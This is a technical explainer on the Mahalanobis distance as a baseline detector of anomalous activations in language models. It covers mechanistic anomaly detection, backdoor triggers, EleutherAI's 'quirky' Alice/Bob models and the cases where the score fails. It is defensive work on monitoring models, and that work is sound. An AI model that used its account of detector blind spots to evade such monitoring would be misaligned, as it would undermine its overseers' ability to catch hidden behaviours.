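# Mahalanobis distance as a baseline score for detecting anomalous model activations, and when it fails

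## What is being detected, and what is a baseline score for?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a data set, in units set by how much the data vary in each direction. A step of a given length therefore counts for more in a direction where the data vary less. Machine learning researchers use the distance to look for anomalies inside neural networks. They run a network on examples of normal behaviour, record the numbers it computes along the way, and score each new input by how far its numbers lie from the centre of that record. The method takes little compute and needs no examples of the misbehaviour it is meant to catch. It separates normal from abnormal cases almost perfectly on some language models, but does about as well as chance on others with much the same training.

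### Activations and trusted data

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, called the layer's activation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer.

Most current language models are transformers, and researchers usually take a transformer's activations from its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that initially represents the token) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. So one activation from the middle of the model can combine information about the word at that position, the topic of the text and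 what the model has computed so far about the answer. Activation vectors range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Many of the models in the tests below were fine-tuned, which means they were trained further on a narrower set of examples after their original training. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a common method that uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training only small low-rank matrices added to each layer.

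A detector also needs some picture of what is normal, and it gets this from trusted data: examples on which the model is taken to behave normally. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, put the problem from the side of a defender who receives a finished model, knows nothing about its training, and holds a set of such examples. New inputs then arrive, and the defender has to say which of them the model is handling abnormally. As Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, points out, the difficulty is that nobody has labelled any of the new inputs as normal or anomalous. With labels this would be ordinary supervised learning, and one could train a classifier on the two piles. Without them, the detector can only learn the shape of the trusted data and flag departures from it. (The trust is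 an assumption. If anomalies have slipped into the trusted set, the detector will learn them as normal.)

### An unusual process, which need not mean an unusual input

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 post by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, gave an influential answer to the question of which departures from normal matter. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not output.) The post imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that is very good at predicting what the cameras will show. In all the trusted cases where a diamond appears on camera, it appears because the diamond is still there. In a new case, the model might again predict a picture of a diamond, but because a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video or tampers with the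 cameras. Christiano proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction on the trusted cases, then checking whether that reason still explains the prediction in each new case. This task is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and it means flagging inputs on which a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks ordinary.

This is different from looking for strange inputs. Christiano separates the two explicitly, since a model might treat a very odd input normally and behave anomalously on an input that looks innocuous. It is also different from looking for wrong answers. In the robbery, the model's prediction is correct, since the cameras really will show a diamond. Keenan and colleagues give a similar example of an image classifier that answers "airplane" in one case because the picture has the features of an airplane, and in another because someone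 has stamped a small checkerboard on it. The checkerboard is the trigger of a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the trigger is present in the input. If the stamped picture happens to show an airplane, the defender can't detect the backdoor by checking whether the answer is right.

Christiano recommends backdoors as the test case for experimenters because a backdoored model has two qualitatively different mechanisms and it is clear which inputs use which. The detector is given the triggered input and only has to recognise it as an attack. ARC expects this to be "radically easier" than determining whether a model has a backdoor by inspecting it without a triggered input.

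There is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and Jenner calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC's approach was to look for formal explanations of a model's behaviour and test whether they carry over to new inputs. The Mahalanobis distance is a simpler method that treats an activation as a point in space, without considering how the network produced it or what later layers will do with it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) states the hypothesis behind its use, that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. But an unusual process may leave activations well inside the normal range, and an ordinary process applied to an unfamiliar subject may push them far outside it.

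### Grading a detector

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher when the input looks less like the trusted data. The most common metric for evaluating these scores is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an anomalous input, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

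Suppose four normal inputs score 2, 3, 5 and 8, and three anomalous inputs score 4, 7 and 9. The AUROC is the fraction of the twelve anomalous-normal pairs in which the anomalous input scores higher. The anomalous 4 is higher than two of the normal scores, the 7 is higher than three, and the 9 is higher than all four, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the anomalous inputs tend to lie closer to the trusted data than the normal ones do. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all seven would not change it.

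The AUROC does not depend on any threshold for raising an alarm. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for reporting it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, since the right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. But the AUROC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are. Suppose ten of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, and a threshold catches nine of them while flagging 5% of the normal inputs. The detector then raises about 500 false alarms for its nine catches, yet its AUROC would be the same if half of the inputs were anomalous.

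Research on image classifiers often uses a second metric, the FPR95, which does fix a threshold. In that work, the detector is meant to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the data it was fitted on. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. The FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it also accepts, so lower is better. With 200 normal inputs, the threshold is set so that 190 pass. If 30 out of 100 out-of-distribution inputs also pass, the FPR95 is 30%. The name can mislead because a "false positive" here is a missed out-of-distribution input, not a false alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for example, counts normal images as the positive class.

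### Why a cheap score matters

A baseline is a simple method that more elaborate ones have to beat. To fit the Mahalanobis score, one runs the model over the trusted data once and computes the mean of the activations and their covariance matrix, which describes how they spread around that mean. This doesn't require training a second model. The method that Keenan and colleagues propose takes far more computation. It draws a sequence of slightly altered copies of the model's weights, computes the loss on the trusted examples and on the test input under each copy, and tests whether the losses rise and fall together. The extra computation may well be worthwhile, but only if the method catches anomalies that the Mahalanobis score misses, so they include the Mahalanobis distance among the methods they compare it with.

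A new detector can look like progress only because the baseline is weak. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested many detectors on 44 image classifiers and averaged the FPR95 over five sets of out-of-distribution images. The simplest detector, which uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer, averaged 52.7%, and the plain Mahalanobis score averaged 42.5%. A new method that reached 45% would look like a clear advance over the first but slightly worse than the second. Of the twelve detectors that were not variants of the Mahalanobis score, only one had a better average, by 0.6 of a percentage point. However, the Mahalanobis score did very well on some classifiers and poorly on others of similar accuracy.

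Jenner also sees a use for baselines in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a network do. Researchers could test a tool for decomposing activations by measuring whether a simple anomaly detector improves when it runs on the tool's output instead of the raw activations. Measuring this is much easier than judging whether the tool has produced any real understanding.

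Such a comparison is fair only if the detectors are given the same data. An online detector has only trusted data before it scores the first new input. An offline detector also gets the test inputs as a batch, labelled as test inputs but not as normal or anomalous. Johnston and colleagues link online detection to high-stakes settings, where one wants to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens. They link offline detection to developers who are content to collect suspicious cases and gradually make the behaviour rarer.

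Scoring a whole batch together should help most when the anomalies resemble one another, because many similar cases form a cluster or add spread in one direction. It should help much less if every anomaly is of a new kind. The Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean is an online score, so it doesn't use the rest of the batch.

### The quirky-model test

Much of the evidence about the score on language models comes from one family of experiments, begun by Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the University of Washington. They fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a fallible rule when it contains "Bob". They call the results quirky models, and built 96 of them by fine-tuning eight models separately on each of twelve data sets of two-choice questions.

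Bob's rules are systematic and are meant to resemble mistakes a person might plausibly make. In the addition data set, the prompt states a sum and the model has to call it true or false. Bob accepts a sum only if its stated result equals the true result with the first digit raised by one. The model should therefore answer "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob when the prompt says 27 + 45 = 72, and the reverse when it says 27 + 45 = 82. In the hemisphere data set, the model has to say whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. Bob answers yes if the city's longitude is greater than zero, which means it is in the east, so he is wrong about New York and Sydney but right about Tokyo.

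In the Tokyo example, Alice and Bob both say yes, so checking the answer can't tell them apart. But if the fine-tuning has worked, the model computes that answer differently in each context. The detector has to flag every Bob prompt, including the ones with correct answers, which makes the test a fair small-scale model of Christiano's problem. Johnston and colleagues report results separately for questions where the two characters agree and where they disagree.

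The examples also vary in difficulty, which is measured differently in each data set, such as by the size of the smaller number in an addition or the population of a city (models tend to know less about small places). Mallen and colleagues call the easiest quarter of the examples easy and the hardest quarter hard. They fit the detector on Alice's easy examples only, then grade it on how well it separates Bob's hard examples from Alice's hard examples. This imitates a situation in which people can verify a model's answers to easy questions and want to know whether to trust it on the rest. Both test groups are harder than the trusted data, so a detector that reacted only to difficulty would score them alike and get a grade near 0.5.

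The original version was flawed because every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob", a name absent from the data used to fit the detector. As EleutherAI later noted on its research blog, a detector could get a perfect result just by telling the two names apart. It could do this from activations alone, because they carry information about the words in the prompt. Such a detector might do just as well on a model that answered Alice and Bob in the same way, so a high AUROC on this version is weak evidence that the detector has found an unusual process.

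Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, on the full set of names, so that each model had the chance to learn which names call for which way of answering. The detector sees much less:

| | Trusted split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Alice-like only | Alice-like and Bob-like |
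| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Names | First four Alice-like names | Last twelve Alice-like and last twelve Bob-like names |

The two splits share no names and no questions. The normal test prompts now contain unfamiliar names too, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly. This made detection harder on most of the data sets. But the model has to represent internally which group a name belongs to in order to answer in two ways, and a detector might still use that representation as a shortcut instead of responding to the reasoning that follows.

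Fine-tuning does not always produce the two ways of answering, so the model itself has to be checked. Johnston and colleagues do this with a measure they call quirkiness. They put the same question to the model once with Alice's name and once with Bob's, and compare the probability it gives to each character's answer in the two cases. If the model does not on average favour the named character's answer, its quirkiness is zero or less. They did not expect any detector to work on such a model, since it has no second way of answering to detect.

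## What is the Mahalanobis distance, and why does it rank inputs as a fitted Gaussian does?

*On the generalized distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis, 1936) describes a measure of the distance between two populations, using several measurements at once. *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance* (Chaudhuri, 2020) traces the measure to a 1920 request for help with body measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta.

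Anomaly detection uses a version that compares a single point with one population. With only one measurement, this is the familiar z-score. If the trusted values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 16 lies three standard deviations out, and its squared distance is 9. An activation has many coordinates, and they are usually correlated, so a single variance is not enough and the whole covariance matrix takes its place:

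D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance, x is the new activation, μ is the mean of the trusted activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Σ has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, corresponds to dividing by the variance in the squared z-score. The inverse exists only if the trusted data vary in every direction, which is one reason estimating Σ from few examples causes problems. Some researchers use D as the anomaly score and others use D², but the choice doesn't affect the AUROC.

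### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The trusted points form a narrow cloud along the diagonal. When one coordinate is high, the other is nearly always high too.

Take the two test points (2, 2) and (1, −1). In ordinary distance, the first lies 2.83 from the mean and the second only 1.41. For this covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) works out as

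D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

For (2, 2) this gives 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2. For (1, −1) it gives 3.8/0.19, or 20. So the point nearer the mean gets a much higher anomaly score. Each of its coordinates is only one standard deviation from the mean, which is not unusual, but it is unusual for one to be above its mean while the other is below.

The diagonal Mahalanobis distance, a variant that takes less computation, divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores the correlations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the difference between the activations at successive layers. In the example, the diagonal variant gives squared distances of 8 and 2, so it ranks the two points in the opposite order.

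### Eigenvectors and whitening

The number 20 is easier to understand with a different set of axes. Every covariance matrix has eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector uᵢ comes with an eigenvalue λᵢ, the variance of the data along it. Inverting Σ keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each λᵢ by 1/λᵢ. The formula then becomes a sum with one term for each direction:

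D² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(x − μ))² / λᵢ

(The Σ with a subscript is a summation sign.) Each term is the point's squared distance from the mean along one direction, divided by the variance in that direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use this form to study which directions a detector depends on, and note that directions with smaller variance get larger weights.

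In the example, one eigenvector runs along the diagonal, with variance 1.9, and the other runs across it, with variance 0.1. The point (2, 2) lies along the first, at a squared distance of 8 from the mean, so its D² is 8/1.9, or about 4.2. The point (1, −1) lies along the second, at a squared distance of 2, so its D² is 2/0.1, or 20. A step from the mean across the diagonal therefore adds 19 times as much to D² as a step of the same length along it.

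One can also stretch and squeeze the space until the cloud is round, and then measure with an ordinary ruler. Statisticians call this whitening. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, define it as multiplying the data by a matrix W such that the result has variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlations. This requires WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The ordinary squared length of a whitened point, measured from the mean, is then

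(W(x − μ))ᵀ (W(x − μ)) = (x − μ)ᵀ WᵀW (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = D²

Infinitely many matrices W meet the condition. Kessy and colleagues show that they differ only by a rotation. Rotating the data about its centre doesn't change any point's distance from the centre, so all of them give the same D². One of them, Σ^(−1/2), is called Mahalanobis whitening. Another uses the eigenvectors as the new axes and divides each coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis. It moves (2, 2) to about (2.05, 0) and (1, −1) to about (0, 4.47), so (1, −1) is clearly farther out.

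### The Gaussian likelihood

Another natural way to score a new activation is to fit a probability distribution to the trusted data and ask how probable the activation is under it. The obvious choice of distribution is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. In d dimensions its density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−D²/2)

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, a number that grows with the volume of the cloud. The Gaussian that best fits the trusted data is the one with their mean and their covariance matrix, so it needs exactly the two things that the Mahalanobis distance already uses. Taking the negative logarithm, which makes improbable points score high, gives

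−log p(x) = D²/2 + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ|

The last two terms do not depend on x, so D² and the negative log-likelihood rank any set of inputs in the same order. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95.

In the example, the two constant terms are 1.84 and −0.83, which sum to 1.01. The negative log-likelihood is 2.1 + 1.0, about 3.1, at (2, 2) and 10 + 1.0, about 11.0, at (1, −1). The Gaussian density is therefore about 2,700 times as high at (2, 2) as at (1, −1).

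In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) made the same derivation for language models. They fitted a Gaussian to the activations at each layer of three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and used the negative log-likelihood to measure how surprising each token was at that layer. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) applies the idea to a single number, the angle between a prompt's activation and a reference direction. It fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the angles of normal prompts and scores a new prompt by the negative log-likelihood of its angle. This ranks prompts by their squared z-scores, so an unusually small angle counts as much as an unusually large one.

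The equivalence depends on those two terms being constant. Li and colleagues score a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens, so a sum of log-likelihoods includes the constant once per token. This doesn't affect the ranking of sentences of equal length, but summed log-likelihoods and summed squared distances can rank sentences of different lengths differently. The rankings can also differ when comparing two Gaussians with different covariance matrices, because ½ log |Σ| no longer cancels.

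### From a distance to a probability

If the trusted data are Gaussian, the whitened coordinates of a normal input are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. D² is the sum of their squares, so by definition it has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

This lets one turn a score into a statement about how rare it is. Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford (2016), in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*, had neuropsychology in mind. A patient takes several tests, and the clinician wants to know what share of the healthy population has a more unusual profile of results. In two dimensions the share is simply exp(−D²/2). For (2, 2) it is 12%, which is unremarkable. For (1, −1) it is about one in 22,000. (With a mean and covariance matrix estimated from a sample, the exact distribution is a rescaled F distribution instead. Elfadaly and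 colleagues found in simulations that reading the share off either distribution gives a biased estimate.)

The chi-squared distribution has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so in high dimensions normal inputs typically score far from 0. Some 8-billion-parameter Llama models, for example, have activations with 4,096 coordinates. If these activations were exactly Gaussian, D² would average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, and nearly every normal input would score between 3,800 and 4,400. An activation exactly at the mean would score 0 and rank as the most normal, even though normal inputs would almost never produce such an activation.

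Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, discuss how the density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the centre, but in high dimensions most of its mass lies close to a sphere of radius √d. They describe an alternative, the typicality test, which flags points whose log-density is unusually high or unusually low. The Mahalanobis score flags only points far from the mean, so an anomaly that pulls activations towards the trusted mean lowers the score. If most anomalies did this, the AUROC would fall below 0.5.

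Even a perfect Gaussian fit would not make the score a good detector of any particular anomaly. Chaudhuri explains that when two populations share a covariance matrix, Fisher's linear discriminant (a classical method for telling groups apart) assigns a new point to the population whose mean is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. The statistician C. R. Rao proved this rule optimal when both populations are Gaussian. An anomaly detector has only the normal mean, so it can measure how far an input lies from normal but not whether the input lies closer to the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution, and the distribution alone does not determine which of them should count as normal.

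### When the data are not Gaussian

The formula for D² requires only a mean and an invertible covariance matrix, which almost any data set can provide. The data don't have to be Gaussian, and the score may work very well when they aren't.

Suppose the trusted points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2 around the origin, and every anomaly falls outside the disc. The variance in each direction is 1 and there is no correlation, so D² is the ordinary squared distance from the origin. Every anomaly scores above 4 and no trusted point does, so the AUROC is 1. The ranking is perfect even though the Gaussian's probabilities are wrong, since under the chi-squared distribution 13.5% of normal points would score above 4.

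Real activations often deviate in the opposite direction, with more points far from the mean than a Gaussian would have. Müller and Hein checked this on image classifiers by comparing the lengths of real activation vectors with those of vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians. The drawn vectors varied little in length. In SwinV2-B, the real lengths had heavy tails, meaning that extreme lengths were much more common than in the Gaussian samples. In ViT-augreg, the real lengths roughly matched the Gaussian samples. The Mahalanobis score is known to work very well on ViT-augreg, and the heavy tails appeared in models where it works badly. A poor Gaussian fit may therefore be a warning sign, even though the score doesn't require a good fit.

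One can see how much heavy tails matter for the probabilities by swapping the distribution in the two-dimensional example. Student's t distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, and the multivariate version with 3 degrees of freedom can have exactly the same mean and covariance matrix. The two test points keep their distances, but the share of normal points lying farther out changes:

| | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
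|---|---|---|
| D² | 4.2 | 20 |
| Share of normal points farther out, if Gaussian | 12% | 0.005% |
| Share farther out, if Student's t | 8% | 1% |

A detector that flags inputs with D² of 20 or more would raise a false alarm on one in 22,000 normal inputs if they followed a Gaussian distribution, but on about one in 96 if they followed the t distribution.

A practical approach is to rank inputs by D² and set any threshold from the scores of actual trusted examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) takes this approach with its Mahalanobis baseline. It converts distances to a scale from 0 to 1, in one version according to where each distance falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training distances. This scaling requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

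Li and colleagues assume that activations are Gaussian. They cite earlier evidence that language models' activations sometimes are not, but keep the assumption because it is unclear what would fit better. They fitted the Gaussian to 1,000 ordinary English sentences and tested it on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. With RoBERTa's activations, the unacceptable sentence got the higher score in 83% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

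### Is it a Laplace density?

In its second research update on anomaly detection, EleutherAI describes the Mahalanobis distance as scoring by a Laplace density with mean and covariance estimated from the training data. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. In one dimension, its log density falls in proportion to the absolute distance from the mean, while the Gaussian's falls in proportion to the squared distance. Whether EleutherAI's description is right depends on which multidimensional version of the Laplace distribution one uses.

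The Gaussian ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance because its density depends on x only through D² and falls as D² rises. Any distribution with both properties gives the same ranking. Distributions with the first property are called elliptical, because their contours of equal density are ellipses (or ellipsoids, in more dimensions). Student's t, in the table above, and the standard symmetric multivariate Laplace distribution are both elliptical, and their densities also fall as D² rises. If EleutherAI's description refers to this Laplace distribution, it is correct, and it would be equally correct with a Gaussian or a t distribution instead.

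The second property, that density falls with distance from the mean, also matters. If the trusted points all lay on a circle around the mean, the contours would be round, but the density would not fall with distance. An anomaly at the centre would have a D² of 0 and score as more normal than every trusted point.

The other way to build a multidimensional Laplace distribution is to give each coordinate its own one-dimensional Laplace distribution, independent of the rest. The negative log-likelihood is then

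−log p(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − μᵢ| / bᵢ + constant

where bᵢ sets the spread of coordinate i. This is a sum of absolute values, and its contours are diamonds instead of ellipses. The two rankings can disagree even when there are no correlations at all. Let both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and compare (2.5, 0) with (1.5, 1.5). The squared Mahalanobis distances are 6.25 and 4.5, so the first point is the more anomalous. The sums of absolute values are 2.5 and 3, so under independent Laplace coordinates the second one is.

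The distinction matters for EleutherAI's own work, because the remark comes from an experiment with a normalising flow (a trained, invertible map that reshapes activations to follow a simple distribution) whose simple distribution had independent Laplace coordinates. EleutherAI compared scores from that fixed distribution with Mahalanobis distances, and presented the Mahalanobis distance as the same kind of density with its parameters estimated from data. But estimating the mean and spread of independent Laplace coordinates would still give a sum of absolute values, so the two scores differed in the shape of their contours as well as in where their parameters came from.

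### Changing the coordinates

The coordinates in which a network happens to store its activations are somewhat arbitrary, so it is reassuring that many changes of coordinates leave the Mahalanobis distance alone. Suppose one replaces every activation x, trusted and new, by y = Ax + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b any fixed vector, and then fits the detector again. The new mean is Aμ + b and the new covariance matrix is AΣAᵀ. The difference between a point and the mean becomes A(x − μ), and the new squared distance is

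(A(x − μ))ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (A(x − μ)) = (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Each A cancels with its inverse, leaving the original distance. The Mahalanobis distance therefore doesn't change when we double one coordinate, rotate the whole space or pass the activations through an invertible weight matrix. Ordinary distance is also unchanged by rotation, but doubling one coordinate changes it. The diagonal Mahalanobis distance accounts for the doubling, but generally changes under rotation.

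The proof needs the exact inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, but *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* adds a small constant to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it, a common way to keep the inverse stable. Rotations still don't change the adjusted distance, but rescaling a coordinate now does, because the constant becomes larger or smaller relative to that coordinate's variance.

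A nonlinear map, even an invertible one, can change the distances enough to reverse their order. Suppose the trusted values are 1, 10 and 100, and the new ones are 0.01 and 120. The trusted mean is 37 and the variance is 1,998, so the squared distance is about 0.7 for 0.01 and about 3.4 for 120. After taking base-10 logarithms, the trusted values become 0, 1 and 2, with mean 1 and variance 2/3, and the squared distances become 13.5 for 0.01 and about 1.7 for 120.

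Le Lan and Dinh explain why this problem affects every method that scores by density, even one that uses the exact true density. An invertible map lowers the density around a point in proportion to how much it stretches the space there, and raises it where it squeezes the space. A linear map stretches the space by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves the order of the densities. A nonlinear map can stretch some regions and squeeze others, and Le Lan and Dinh show how to construct one that gives each point any chosen density. They argue that whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Scoring by density therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the chosen coordinates are suitable.

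With neural networks the assumption is hard to avoid, because successive layers are related by nonlinear maps. The same input can have an ordinary activation at one layer and an extreme one at the next, even if the second layer only re-expresses the information in the first. Janiak and colleagues deliberately change the distances by dividing each activation by a power of its own length before fitting the detector, which changes the activation's length but not its direction. Varying the power changes the detector's accuracy, even though the network and the formula for D² stay the same.

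## What must be chosen before the formula becomes a detector?

Because the same input can look ordinary at one layer and extreme at the next, the formula for D² is not yet a detector. Someone has to decide where in the network to take the activations, how to invert a covariance matrix that may have no inverse, how to merge the scores of several layers, and how high a score should raise an alarm. In outline, the procedure is:

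```
choose a set of layers and a token position
split the trusted inputs into a fitting set and a held-out set

for each layer:
    X  = activations of the fitting set      # n rows, d columns
    mu = mean of the rows of X
    S  = covariance matrix of the rows of X
    P  = inverse of S, or a substitute for it

score(input):
    for each layer:
        x  = activation of the input
        D2 = (x - mu)^T P (x - mu)
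    return the D2 values combined into one number

threshold = 95th percentile of the held-out scores
flag a new input if score(input) > threshold
```

Most of the difficulty is in the line that computes P.

### Layer and token position

A transformer language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so only the activation at the last prompt token can reflect the whole prompt. The model also produces the first word of its answer from that position. Mallen and colleagues apply several of their probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) there. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* introduces a method, LCF, that also uses the last prompt token, so it can block a reply before the model writes any of it.

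In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead score the reply, token by token, to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They found that a disguised prompt often looks harmless until the model starts to comply. Scores for single tokens are noisy, so they average over a window of eight tokens after trimming the extremes. However, they fit their Gaussians to instruction tokens and score reply tokens, so part of each distance reflects the difference between the two. Their score subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to malicious instructions, which should cancel some of this difference. A detector with only trusted data has no second Gaussian, so it should be fitted and scored at the same token position.

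There is no equally simple rule for choosing the layer. Mallen and colleagues found that early layers carried little signal and that probes on middle layers generalised better than probes on late ones. For their probes, they picked the earliest layer whose gain in AUROC over chance on trusted questions was at least 95% of the best layer's. This requires no anomalies, but it selects a layer with information about the right answer, and anomalies may not stand out there. In LCF's backdoor tests, the best single layer ranged from 3 to 45, depending on the model and the attack.

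Picking the layer with the highest AUROC requires labelled anomalies, which the defender doesn't have. A "best layer" result therefore shows what information the activations contain, but it overstates how well a detector could perform in use.

### Fewer examples than coordinates

A covariance matrix for d coordinates has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 8.4 million when d is 4,096. The usual estimate from n trusted activations is

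S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

where x̄ is their mean. The differences xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. If n is no larger than d, there is at least one direction in which the trusted activations don't vary at all. S has an eigenvalue of 0 in that direction, and D² would require dividing by it.

One solution is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces each nonzero eigenvalue λ with 1/λ and leaves the zeros unchanged. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis* uses it. According to a comment in the code, rounding can make the problem worse, since a matrix may be invertible in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit.

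The pseudo-inverse always gives a score, but the score can be misleading. If the only trusted points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), their mean is the origin and their variance along the first axis is 2, so each has a D² of 1/2. The point (0, 100) differs from the mean only along the second axis, where the eigenvalue is 0, so its D² is 0 and the detector ranks it as more normal than either trusted point.

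The equal scores of the two trusted points are not a coincidence. Put the differences xᵢ − x̄ in the rows of a matrix X, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). The squared distances of the trusted points are then the diagonal entries of

(n − 1) X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The matrix X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ is a projection onto the column space of X. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), that space consists of all lists of n numbers that sum to zero. Projecting onto it means subtracting the average from a list, and the matrix that does this has 1 − 1/n in every diagonal entry. Every trusted point therefore has

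D² = (n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n

Whitening turns any triangle into an equilateral one, whose corners are all equally far from its centre. Likewise, whitening n points in n − 1 dimensions puts them all at the same distance from their centre, so an anomalous example accidentally included in the trusted data gets the same score as all the others.

New inputs get different scores, but the trusted scores don't indicate what those will be. Suppose 1,000 trusted activations come from a Gaussian with equal variance in all 4,096 directions. Each of them scores 998. A new normal activation scores only about 320 on average, because about three quarters of its squared distance from the mean lies outside the span of the trusted data and doesn't contribute to the score.

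Another common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis* adds one millionth. The inverse then exists, but a direction with no trusted variance gets a weight of a million, instead of the zero it gets from the pseudo-inverse, so the score depends almost entirely on how far an input lies outside the span. This may detect anomalies well or badly, but it is a different detector from the pseudo-inverse version, which is also called Mahalanobis distance.

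### Somewhat more examples than coordinates

Once n is larger than d, S normally has an inverse, but the inverse is too large. For Gaussian data, its average is

(n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

times the true inverse. With d = 4,096 and n = 8,192 the factor is about 2. With n = 4,200 it is about 41.

The error differs from direction to direction, so it can change the ranking, whereas doubling every D² would not. Suppose all the true variances are 1 and there are twice as many examples as coordinates. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the eigenvalues of S then range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Two directions with the same true variance can therefore differ in weight by a factor of 34.

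Estimating the matrix from a limited sample makes anomalies harder to detect. With 8,192 examples, the standard deviation of D² on normal inputs is about 256, compared with 91 for the true matrix, a factor of 2.8. The amount that a displacement of a given size adds to D² only doubles on average, so the displacement stands out less from the normal variation.

### Three remedies

Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

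(1 − α) S + α v I

Here v is the average variance over all coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture has an inverse whenever α and v are above 0. Directions in which the trusted data don't vary get a moderate weight, 1/(αv), instead of zero or a million. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix, but this α may not minimise the error of the inverse or maximise the AUROC.

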